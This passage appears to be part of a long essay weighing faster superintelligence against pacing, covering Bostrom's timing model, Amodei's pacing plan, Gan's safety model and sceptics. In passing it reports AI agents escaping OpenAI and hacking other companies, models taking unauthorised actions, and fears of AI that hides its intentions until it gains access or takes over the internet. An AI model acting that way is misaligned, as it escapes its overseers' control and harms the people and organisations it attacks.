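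Bostrom considers the opposite view, that years beyond about 70 add little to a life. On that view, the young have the most to lose from a catastrophe, and the best launch date for superintelligence would be significantly later. He rejects it because superintelligence might remove the illness and loneliness that old age now brings. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

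That is good evidence that old people value their lives, but weaker evidence that they would risk death for a chance to live longer, since people who value every remaining month might also refuse to risk losing them all. The argument from poverty works only if poor people get the treatments. In the models, everyone gets the same longer life, yet Bostrom concedes in the comments that expensive longevity drugs might not make much difference worldwide.

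### Consent, children and who gains

In the comments on Bostrom's post, Jan Kulveit raises a concern similar to Haggstrom's about consent. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and Kulveit objects that the analysis leaves out the patient's preferences. Bostrom replies that a patient can make the final decision and still want someone to work out the risks. He adds that whoever decides about AI will probably not do so by an ideal or fully legitimate process, so it is useful to know which way to nudge the decision. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but not of acting on the result without consent.

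Kulveit also points out that people want things the calculation omits, such as happy lives for their children and a world that does not end. Bostrom answers that old people who love their grandchildren may prefer a later launch, while young people who love their grandparents may prefer an earlier one, and that these wishes roughly cancel out. That may be true of relatives who are already alive, but it does not address the wishes of someone who hopes for grandchildren not yet born.

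Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says the catastrophe probability can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Suppose someone offered to kill 97 of every 100 people so that the other three could live for 1,400 years. In the now-or-never model, this is exactly as good as a 97 percent chance of killing everyone, and slightly better than doing nothing. Most people would find the offer monstrous. Yet anyone who cares even a little about humanity's survival should prefer it to the gamble, because about 246 million people would survive.

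Bostrom has replied that killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that the offer would leave survivors and victims with very unequal lives. His point about inequality is sound, but the first is less convincing, because people who launch a machine they believe has a large chance of killing everyone are doing more than letting something happen.

Another commenter on Bostrom's post notes that some outcomes could be worse than death. If a few powerful people controlled a superintelligence, they could keep everyone else in servitude permanently. The models include only success and extinction. A small chance of servitude would barely change the 97 percent threshold, but if long, miserable lives were as likely as long, happy ones, and as bad as the happy lives were good, the expected benefit would disappear.

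Haggstrom accuses Bostrom of giving himself a "deniability clause" that lets him disown any reckless conclusion as merely the output of a person-affecting calculation. In the comments, Bostrom says he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, and describes it as one voice in a "moral parliament". The paper's title and introduction make its limited scope clear. But "swift to harbor" reads as advice, and a hurried policymaker could easily take it that way.

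### From the model to a policy

Bostrom says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. It leaves out future generations and more exotic matters such as the moral status of digital minds, and it treats the launch date as something one person could set at will.

Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. A pause that comes too early might look pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it mattered. Work could move to less careful developers or to the military. If chips and algorithms kept improving in the meantime, AI could advance suddenly when the pause ended. A temporary pause could also become permanent, perhaps because the people in charge were always healthy enough to prefer waiting a little longer. He attaches no probabilities to these dangers, and he grants that even a failed campaign might bring more money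 for safety work.

The form of the pause matters too. Bostrom is most favourable to one in which the leading developer uses its lead over competitors to take extra precautions. This needs no new authority to enforce it, and it ends automatically when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer but might push work into military programmes. A worldwide ban could avoid that if inspectors could verify it, but it would be more likely to become permanent or create an oppressive system of control. Bostrom also suggests an agreement under which the United States and China would suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle.

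He estimates that the leading developer is only a few months ahead. That might be enough for the 3.6-month pause, but a developer that paused alone for 1.3 years or 6.3 years would lose its lead. The longer pauses in his tables would need competitors or governments to cooperate.

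## The case for building more slowly

In two essays from September and November 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposes a slowdown that rival companies and governments would join. He wants companies to keep training better models but take long enough over each one to make it safe, and he wants outsiders to check that they do. Amodei thinks the benefits and the dangers are both enormous. He wants the benefits partly because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

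Others in the industry had already asked for something similar. In July, 1,134 laboratory employees signed the letter described in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). *'A billion deaths'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI acknowledged in September that the industry might need to slow its training of new models. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had both halted some training after their models took unauthorised actions.

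### Why now

When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people much. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models do misbehave, so researchers can learn from them what goes wrong and how to prevent it. He believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.

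He also thinks there is less time than there was. Since about the summer of 2026, he writes, AI has advanced drastically faster, mainly because it is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. This process, called recursive self-improvement, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The escape of OpenAI agents that summer also worried him, although it did little damage. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

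He puts the possible damage from such a takeover at hundreds of billions of dollars. People could recover from a disaster of that size, so his argument about extinction depends on his expectation that the damage would grow as AI became more powerful. His point about research is stronger, since today's models give safety researchers more to study than those of 2023 did, though this doesn't show how much protection each month of study provides.

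### Loaded dice

In the second essay, Amodei gives examples of how AI's risks depend on people's choices rather than on "grim cosmic dice". Whether someone can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on its safeguards and how well the developer has tested them. The risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can see what is happening inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back if something looks wrong. Carefully built AI could also help defend against AI that others build badly. He writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small".

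Choices clearly matter, but the best available ones may still not be good enough. A surgeon's skill changes the odds of an operation, yet some operations are too dangerous for any surgeon to attempt. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this part of the case more than he argues for it, and that he has to believe it because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy.

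That strategy is a "race to the top", in which a successful company adopts careful practices and its rivals copy them to compete for staff and customers. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and that those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. He admits that the strategy works best for a leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks the safety benefits don't justify the added speed, because rivals copy the speed as well as the safety practices, and those practices are still badly inadequate.

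### Three steps and five principles

The September essay sets out three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, so that they can check its safety work and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this needs government support, because companies that coordinate could face legal trouble.
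3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

The November essay adds five principles for legislation:

- **Risk assessment.** Companies assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, test the models.
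- **Embedded evaluators.** The first of the three steps becomes a legal duty.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, a company may not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.
- **Pacing the frontier.** By Lifland's account, Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

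He would let the government block internal training as well as commercial releases. He also wants states to stay free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

Anthropic has already adopted some of this voluntarily. It has let in outside evaluators, and it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. It is also delaying the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*.

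Amodei runs a company that profits from building AI, and his plan suits that company fairly well. The plan lets Anthropic keep training and selling models, and it would bind competitors to similar rules. Amodei says coordinated pacing would let developers take time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage. Parekh relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news of the November plan. This suggests investors did not expect the plan to cost the company much, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

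Amodei may still be right, and a cynical chief executive could have said nothing. But readers should look hardest at the claims his business depends on, above all the claim that careful companies can build such systems safely. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but in the essay's opening pages he does not say what evidence would convince the company.

### A funder of global health

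Bill Gates, who co-founded Microsoft but has no AI laboratory to defend, has spent much of his fortune on the diseases of poor countries and supports using AI in clinics. In 2023 he called AI's risks "real but manageable", but by August 2026 he was telling Axios that there was "a very high chance of a net negative outcome" on the current course (Fried, 2026, *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition*). He said the good effects were arriving rather slowly and most of the bad ones were imminent.

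On 4 December, Gates published *My open letter to Congress about AI*, addressed to the incoming Congress. He writes that AI will soon be substantially better than people at most tasks, and that comparing it to the personal computer or the internet is "totally misleading". He says he has always wanted technology to advance as fast as possible, but "With AI, my feelings are different."

*Bill Gates wants Congress to vet AI models and favour hiring people* (Stan, 2026) lists the letter's seven requests. Two would spread AI faster, one by having lawmakers use it and the other by paying for trials in public services. Others concern jobs, children, defences against cyberattacks and disease, and a single federal office for AI policy. The request closest to Amodei's plan is that companies share safety evaluations with the government before releasing their most advanced models. *Bill Gates wants new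 Congress to make AI a top priority* (Fried, 2026) adds that regulators would be able to enforce restrictions, and that nobody could release a sufficiently powerful model in a form that lets users remove its safeguards. Gates says he agrees with Amodei's proposals and with similar ones from OpenAI's leaders.

In the September interviews that Osmonbekov describes, though, Gates said AI was powerful enough to drive events that kill a billion people, and he ranked terrorists with AI as a more imminent danger than AI that escapes human control. A billion deaths would be about an eighth of humanity, a terrible disaster but not an existential one. His letter fits this concern about misuse, because checks before release mainly guard against it.

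Gates's support is therefore weak evidence about the chance of extinction, but stronger evidence about whether to delay. He has spent decades paying for vaccines and treatments and knows the harm done when medicine arrives late. He still wants the most powerful AI models to advance more slowly while hospitals and schools adopt AI faster, and a government can do both.

### What a year of safety research might buy

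In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, quantifies the trade-off between safety and delay. Gan models the period between the arrival of an AI that can do all software engineering and one that beats top experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. Gan defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control, which need not mean that everyone dies.

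The model works like this:

1. A laboratory has computing power that doubles every six months. At full speed it spends half on making AI more capable, 5 percent on safety research and the rest on serving customers.
2. Danger builds up with every month a model is in use and with every advance to a stronger one. Going slowly is therefore no help by itself: it adds months of exposure, and each advance is as dangerous as before.
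3. Safety research builds up knowledge, which makes every later model less dangerous.
4. A regulator makes two promises. The monthly danger will stay below a ceiling of about 1 percent, and no advance will come more than 12 months late, so that a rival cannot overtake.

Without any safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so the laboratory would have to halve the danger about 5.8 times. If it put all its computing power into safety, each halving would take about 2.9 months, for a total of just over 17 months. It has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 of permitted delay. If safety research were less than about 0.57 times as productive as assumed, no rule could meet both the danger ceiling and the limit on delay.

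Under Gan's main policy, the laboratory does only safety research for up to a year, then carries out the development it would otherwise have done. Its computing power quadruples over that year, so work that used to need half of it now needs an eighth, and the rest can go to more safety research.

This leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. The 8 percent figure assumes that safety research is about as unproductive as the policy can tolerate, while the 75 percent figure uses the more optimistic central assumption. Using the same assumption for both would therefore favour the policy even more.

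Customers lose all the value of the laboratory's services for the first two years, and 13 percent of the value over five years. The five-year share is much smaller because the services become far more valuable as models improve, so most of the value comes late. Under the central assumption, another version needs only 7.5 months of safety research at the start, and customers lose 4.1 percent of the value.

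Gan takes the main inputs from the judgements of one group, the AI Futures Project, rather than estimating them from data. They include the 75 percent risk, the 18 months and how far behind the rival is. Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research, so Gan fits that to the group's judgements too. Someone who thinks the full-speed risk is 5 percent can't use the 8 percent figure.

The 13 percent refers to the value of services, not to a number of lives. Gan reports that value and the chance of catastrophe without converting one into the other. The services include everything customers pay for, so the figure could reflect a large loss to medical research or a very small one.

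Reading the result as support for Amodei's plan is also odd, because a laboratory that stops all capabilities work for months is pausing, which Amodei says he doesn't want. The policy looks much more like the late pause in Bostrom's timing model.

### Whether 14 days is enough

Olle Häggström thinks Amodei's plan is hopelessly timid. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the plan in Amodei's September essay to slowing to 50. After the November essay, he raised the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He calculates that if six more generations of models separate today's AI from one that nobody can stop, a delay of 14 days per generation adds up to 84 days.

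The AI Futures Project gets an even smaller number from its own model. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait throughout, it would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The 60 to 90 days Amodei wants in law would delay it by 3.5 to 5 months, generously assuming the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. The six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. These are all middle estimates with wide uncertainty.

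Short delays also do little harm, which weakens the objection that slowing down sacrifices patients. The next table is again based on the assumption that AI would prevent all deaths as soon as it arrived. The last column shows how much the chance of extinction would have to fall for a delay to save as many expected lives as it loses, counting only people now alive.

| Measure | Delay | Most deaths it could cause | Reduction in risk that makes up for it |
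|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | 2–3 days | about 0.5 million | less than 0.01 points |
| 14-day wait | 4 weeks | 5 million | 0.06 points |
| 60–90 day wait | 3.5–5 months | 18–26 million | 0.2–0.3 points |
| Amodei's extra "year or two" | 1–2 years | 62–124 million | 0.8–1.5 points |

A year's delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point. Someone who puts the risk at 20 percent should find it easy to believe that a year would achieve this. For someone who puts it at 1 percent, the delay would have to remove three-quarters of the risk, which is a lot to expect from one year. If AI would prevent only one death in ten, a reduction of less than a tenth of a point would be enough to justify the delay.

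Häggström can fairly answer that the 14-day wait has little downside because it does almost nothing. Amodei presents it as an experiment, and Lifland agrees that practising has some value. The sharper dispute is over why Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait by itself. Häggström holds that anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, whatever competitors do.

Stopping unilaterally is hard to fault as a moral principle, but it may not delay the catastrophe. If OpenAI carried on at full speed, a 90-day wait at Anthropic would mostly change which company got there first. Häggström and those who agree with him want companies to stop unilaterally partly to raise the alarm, and whether that worked would depend on how governments and rivals responded.

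Other critics find the whole idea too vague to judge. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, writes that nobody knows what pacing means in practice, so opponents attack things its supporters don't want and supporters promise benefits that might never arrive. More definite versions do exist. The AI Futures Project's options, which Gan sets out, include these:

- Companies must devote at least 70 percent of their computing power to customers and 25 percent to published safety research.
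- Companies may use only models at least nine months old for AI research.
- No company may run more than a 1 percent existential risk in any month, as outside assessors judge it.

Amodei's 14 days is very short compared with the nine-month rule. The monthly limit is looser than it sounds, because a company that ran a 1 percent risk every month for 18 months would run a total risk of about 17 percent. The limit would also depend on assessors measuring a risk that nobody yet knows how to measure.

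### A rival's lead

Governments that worry about China raise the opposite objection, that any slowdown gives up the lead. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project thinks the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. If the leader stopped advancing, the rival would need about a year to catch up.

Amodei agrees that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and gives this as a reason against a pause. But according to Mowshowitz, he thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back, such as continuing to restrict exports. Amodei also wants to seek safety agreements with China, which may conflict with restricting exports.

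Lifland thinks the lead is much too short, because making the risk very small would take many years. The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume research, but as slowly as they could without losing the race. Leicht thinks a pause would be a blunder, because the country that pauses may have to restart from a worse position.

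Gates is sympathetic to a worldwide slowdown but doesn't expect one. Fried reports that Gates told readers in August he would probably support a credible plan for one. In his December letter, he makes a smaller request, for cooperation with China and others on cyberattacks and biological threats, with progress by the time President Trump hosts the G7 summit in 2027.

The objection about China also assumes that the winner can control what it builds. If nobody can control a superintelligence, an American one is as deadly as a Chinese one, and winning the race gains nothing. Protecting the lead is worthwhile only if it gives safety research enough time to succeed. Amodei's year or two is already at or beyond the longest the United States could delay alone without losing its lead. If safety research is half as productive as Gan assumes, the country would have to accept a higher risk, let China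 catch up, or reach an agreement with it.

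## The case that the choice is a false one

People who favor halting, hurrying or pacing AI development all assume that we must trade some safety for some medicine. Other critics reject that assumption, for largely unrelated reasons. Some think safer kinds of AI can supply the cures. Others don't expect any AI to bring cures or catastrophe quickly. Still others think that arguing about either diverts attention from harm that AI companies are doing now.

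### A patient who would rather wait

In *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* (The Atlantic, June 2026), Emma Pierson describes her work on medical AI and the mutation that gives her a very high risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, was 35, and surgeons had removed her ovaries a few weeks earlier. One in four women with her mutation gets breast cancer by 40. Her former mentor, Dario Amodei, predicted in 2024 that AI could cut cancer deaths by 95 percent, but Pierson still hoped that GPT-6, then OpenAI's next model, would be a disappointment.

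One reason is that Pierson doubts AI will cure cancer soon. A chess program can play itself endlessly and get an exact result each time, and AI can get similar feedback in mathematics and coding. Cancer researchers have limited data, have to wait for experiments and trials, and can't experiment freely on patients. She also thinks people have barely used the AI they already have. AlphaFold has not yet transformed drug development, and some programs already match or beat radiologists at many kinds of image analysis.

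Even when trials are slow, building a model later means treatments arrive later. A backlog of unused tools is a better reason to wait. Suppose hospitals can adopt ten new AI tools a year and sixty good ones are already waiting (both figures are invented). Patients would then lose almost nothing from a two-year pause in building new models, unless the new tools were good enough to be adopted ahead of those already waiting.

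According to AI Brief's *AI professor argues cancer promise does not justify rushing frontier AI* (2026), Pierson would wait longer for medical gains to give society more time to deal with AI's effects on jobs, inequality, surveillance, war and people's sense of purpose. These effects worry her more than extinction does. She does accept a trade-off but thinks little would be lost by waiting, though a patient whose cancer has already spread might disagree.

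### Tools instead of replacements

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, has a plan for getting the benefits without the most dangerous systems. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, locates the danger in a combination of three properties:

- **Autonomy:** the AI acts without someone directing each step.
- **Generality:** it can handle many kinds of task and adapt to new ones.
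- **Intelligence:** it does those tasks very well.

An AI system with only one of three properties, intelligence, generality or autonomy, is usually safe enough. AlphaGo plays Go better than any human but does nothing else, and a program that bids in auctions acts on its own but isn't intelligent. Systems with two of the properties are more useful and need careful management. Aguirre wants governments to prevent anyone from building AI that has all three at or above the level of the most capable people.

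They would do this mainly by capping the computing power that developers may use to train and run a model. Only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, so Aguirre thinks inspectors could enforce the caps. Developers whose systems combined all three properties would also face strict liability, meaning they would pay for any harm the systems caused, even if they had been careful. Developers of more limited systems would be shielded from this liability.

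In *Engineering the future*, the chapter on tools in the essay Keep The Future Human, Aguirre argues that medicine would lose surprisingly little if we built better tools instead of a data centre full of artificial geniuses. He says millions of talented people already exist, and the tools would help them more safely. But he acknowledges that cures for all diseases would take longer, which he calls "a real cost", and he answers "maybe" to whether people can manage even the tools.

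He also says that if humanity waits until it can build more powerful AI safely, almost everyone will still enjoy the rewards. That depends on how long the wait is. The 620 million people who might die during a ten-year wait are about one in thirteen of those now alive.

The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), which calls for a prohibition, relies on the same distinction between tools and superintelligence. An accompanying paragraph says that AI tools "may bring unprecedented health and prosperity", then describes the dangers of superintelligence. By the Future of Life Institute's count, almost 65,000 people signed, including eight Nobel laureates, Trump ally Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who served in Democratic administrations. The signatures show that many people want medical AI without superintelligence, but not that AI tools alone could produce all the same cures.

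Much of this case comes from one organisation, Aguirre's institute, which published the statement and employs Emilia Javorsky, a physician who appears in Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*. Javorsky argues that companies are using a false promise of a cure to justify a dangerous race. Pierson offers independent support, having reached a similar view of the medicine from her own research field.

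### Whether tools are enough

General models produced the most famous mathematical results of 2026. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that in November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. In July, the mathematician Terence Tao had written about a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, that came from work with another general model, Fable. If medicine goes the same way, people who use only narrow systems will miss the biggest discoveries.

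Pierson's argument holds up fairly well against these results, because she had already named mathematics as a field that suits AI. A computer can check every line of a proof but can't check a cancer drug that way. The results weaken her doubts about a quick cure less than they weaken the claim that narrow systems are enough for research in general.

Aguirre hopes that engineers will one day prove mathematically that a person can always shut a given AI down. In 2025, they could write proofs of this kind only for short programs and simple properties. AI that is better at mathematics should make such proofs easier, but someone still has to state exactly what "can always shut it down" means for a machine connected to the internet, and that may be harder than the proof itself.

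Some evidence also comes from biology. Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, reports that around 950 AI agents searched a massive DNA database and found, mostly on their own, an enzyme system resembling the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Anthropic's experts don't know what the system does, so it may have no medical use. But the agents were doing biology with little supervision, which is close to the combination Aguirre wants to restrict.

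Rare diseases are a hard case for the tools plan. The Argument, an online magazine, raises the prospect of thousands of superintelligent scientists giving each rare disease the attention that common ones get. The millions of talented humans Aguirre points to offer little hope to a patient whose disease only three of them study. Planned Obsolescence's *The costs of caution* argues more broadly that anyone who thinks people might cure cancer by 2200 should expect a good chance of a cure within years of the arrival of AI that can do human researchers' work.

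Medicine also depends on progress in other fields. Spending more on medical research in 1925 would not have given hospitals MRI scanners, because the scanners needed other industries, such as large-scale production of liquid helium. An AI that knew only medicine could be held back in the same way. Aguirre can answer that his plan allows many specialised tools, and some general ones under close human control, so physicists and engineers would have AI tools too.

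The more serious difficulty is that the same model can be both useful for medicine and dangerous. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it blocked answers to most basic biology questions because it feared that someone might use the model to develop biological weapons. Pierson points out in The Atlantic that the block made Fable 5 far less useful for cancer research than its weaker predecessors. Anthropic could give an unblocked version only to approved laboratories, which would reduce the risk of misuse but not the risk that a model acts against its developers' wishes.

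Autonomy is also easy to add. A programmer can turn a model that answers questions into an agent by writing software that gives it a goal and carries out its commands. A law that allowed such models but banned agents would have to police what customers do as well as what companies train. Aguirre's cap on computing power is meant to avoid this problem by limiting how capable the underlying model can be. But he wrote in March 2025 that tools were probably manageable if they stayed comparable to the best systems of that time, and developers have since built much more capable ones.

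In *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer*, the columnist Joel Thayer (2026) argues that developers should redirect powerful AI from improving itself to curing cancer, instead of limiting its power. This would remove one source of danger, at least while companies complied. It would be hard to enforce, because a model that programs well enough to analyse tumours can also help program its successor.

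How far the choice is false therefore depends on how much of the benefit AI tools can supply, and how soon. If they would prevent nine out of ten of the deaths that superintelligence would prevent, and just as early, then doing without superintelligence would leave only the remaining tenth unprevented. The choice would still be real for those patients.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think both the hopes and the fears are exaggerated. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They call AI "normal" because they think people can keep control of it, as with other technologies, without drastic measures.

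Narayanan and Kapoor separate inventing a method from building useful products with it, and both from getting people to change how they work. Factories took about forty years to get much benefit from electricity, because owners had to redesign whole buildings around electric motors. Hospitals are even slower to trust new software, with good reason. They cite a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice.

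Faster research might not lead to faster progress. In *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor question the prediction that AI will fit a century of progress into a decade. Scientists publish far more papers than they did a century ago, but the rate of discovery has not risen to match. The bottleneck could lie somewhere other than the production of papers, in which case using AI to produce more of them would do little to speed up discovery.

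On this view, harm also arrives slowly, because AI has to work reliably in less important jobs before a company lets it run anything critical. A system that badly misreads its instructions should therefore fail where the damage is small. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. A country with good cyberdefences and disease monitoring is safer whether or not an attacker uses AI. They oppose confining powerful AI to a few companies, partly because a failure at any one of them could then affect everyone.

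This policy has the great advantage of helping under many forecasts. It protects least against extinction, because no one would be left to recover. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that smaller disasters would give warning first, but that assumes a dangerous AI would make mistakes early. Soares and Häggström fear an AI that behaves well until it has the access it needs to do harm.

Slow adoption also doesn't guarantee that a disaster would be slow. To use a diagnostic program, a hospital has to approve it, train staff and change its routines. But the agents that escaped at OpenAI hacked other companies without anyone having to adopt them. The damage was small, which Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly count as evidence of resilience, yet the incident shows that AI can spread without institutions accepting it.

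In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published an article with members of the AI Futures Project, who expect far faster change. Both sides agreed that a truly general AI, if it arrived soon, would not be a normal technology. Much of their dispute is therefore about whether and when anyone will build one.

Other sceptics go further. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale but Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, says that nobody knows how to build superintelligence or whether it is possible. He dismisses the idea that AI will program better versions of itself as a notion futurists have promoted since the 1960s. That dismissal is harder to defend now that Amodei names AI's growing role in building its successors as the main reason for the faster progress of 2026. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, takes a milder position. He grants that AI's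 dangers are real but warns that "doomerism" may be counterproductive.

The historian Rutger Bregman, who used to believe the sceptics, argues in *Yes, you should panic about AI* (2026) that people who called AI a con or a bubble have been wrong for over a decade, while a small group whose predictions seemed insane has kept being right. This is a good reason to distrust confident claims that AI is about to stop improving. It is weaker evidence about extinction, because someone can correctly predict how capable a machine will be and still be wrong about what it will do.

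### Harms that are already here

When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientists Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major published a reply warning against the distraction of "a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". They were concerned about harm from companies that exploited workers, took other people's data, filled the internet with synthetic text and images, and concentrated power. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose what they trained their models on and answer for what the models produced.

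Their objection applies to the promised cures as much as to the predicted catastrophe. If the public is weighing the end of cancer against the end of humanity, an underpaid data worker's problems look trivial by comparison. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball says the AI industry itself has imposed the extinction story.

Critics from poorer countries often focus on who holds power over AI. In *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020), the Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane compares the spread of Western technology companies in Africa to colonialism. She argues that their systems often don't suit African problems and that they hold back local alternatives. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, complained to the United Nations in 2024 that a few people and companies, in even fewer countries, were gaining unprecedented control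 over AI. For someone who shares these concerns, a large total benefit is a weak argument for AI until it is clear who will own the technology and who will receive the treatments.

None of this makes extinction less likely. A company can exploit its workers this year and lose control of a model next year, and a government can pass laws about both. Some companies gain from saying that AI could cause extinction, but that has little bearing on whether it is true. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, say so too, and they signed a statement calling for a ban on the companies' most ambitious product.

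The charge of distraction is also partly a factual claim about people's attention, and experiments have so far found little support for it. On policy, the two camps are closer than their arguments suggest. The Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* lists avoiding concentrated power second among its five principles, after keeping humans in charge. Gebru has argued that engineers can test a system built for a defined task but not one meant to do everything, which is nearly the same as Aguirre's case for tools.

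Some writers in left-wing magazines now raise both concerns together. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* objects to letting ruthless private companies shape the future, whether or not AI causes extinction. In The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) tells readers to be afraid and calls for aggressive regulation.

The critics' better point is that the comparison leaves out things people care about. Teslo (2026), in *Curing cancer won't redeem AI*, argues that people mainly fear losing their agency and purpose, which no cancer treatment would restore. Counting lives on each side also leaves out who gets to decide. Lula's complaint would apply to a launch, a slowdown or a ban if a few companies and governments chose it for everyone else.

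## How much medicine gains, and from what kind of AI

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei predicts that AI could achieve in 5 to 10 years the progress in biology that would otherwise take 50 to 100. By then he expects doctors to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease and to prevent Alzheimer's. He thinks they could also cut cancer deaths by 95 percent or more and perhaps double the human lifespan to 150 years. He admits that he did not use a rigorous method to make these predictions and that their details will almost certainly prove wrong.

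The 5 to 10 years begin only when "powerful AI" exists. Amodei defines this as a general model that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, works on its own for weeks, directs laboratory experiments and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that such a model might be one or two years away, or considerably further. A program that reads scans is very different, so its success or failure is only weak evidence about the forecast.

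### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei reckons that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, leads to more than half of all progress in biology. His examples include CRISPR gene editing, genome sequencing and mRNA vaccines. He thinks powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, for four reasons:

- The same few people often make several of them, so skill seems to matter more than luck.
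- Many came later than they could have. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes.
- Many began as small, neglected projects, so money was not the main obstacle.
- Most don't depend on one another, so AI researchers could work on many at once.

He is very sceptical of a hundredfold speed-up, because cells and animals develop at their own pace and some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.

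The CRISPR example relies partly on hindsight. The 25 years look wasted now that we know which bacterial curiosity mattered, but a biologist in 1990 had many to choose from. Millions of AI researchers could look into all of them, though they would still need laboratories to find out which ones worked.

The cancer forecast also requires more progress than a compressed century would bring. Amodei notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 percent a year. At that rate they would fall by 64 percent in 50 years and 87 percent in 100, and a 95 percent fall would take nearly 150 years.

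Even Amodei's forecast for lifespan is far below the one in Bostrom's timing model, in which people live another 1,400 years on average. If AI instead added 75 years to the 40 that the average person has left, the highest risk at which an immediate launch still raises life expectancy would fall from 97 percent to about 65 percent. Amodei hopes that people who reach 150 might live to see further advances and then live as long as they want, but he says this may not be biologically possible.

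Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, thinks biology is short of laboratory benches and money, not intelligence. She told the Center for Humane Technology that in the 1950s medical knowledge took 50 years to double and now takes 73 days by some estimates, while the number of new treatments regulators approve has stayed flat. She also contrasts the $540 billion or more companies are expected to spend on the race to superintelligence in 2026 with the US National Cancer Institute's $7.2 billion budget.

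Neither comparison fully addresses Amodei's claim, which concerns a few discoveries a decade by a tiny number of people. Such discoveries could be scarce even while many ordinary papers are published. Investors in data centres expect to sell AI services, and most would probably not fund cancer research instead. But Javorsky points out that venture funding for biotech is at a ten-year low, which may be partly because of AI.

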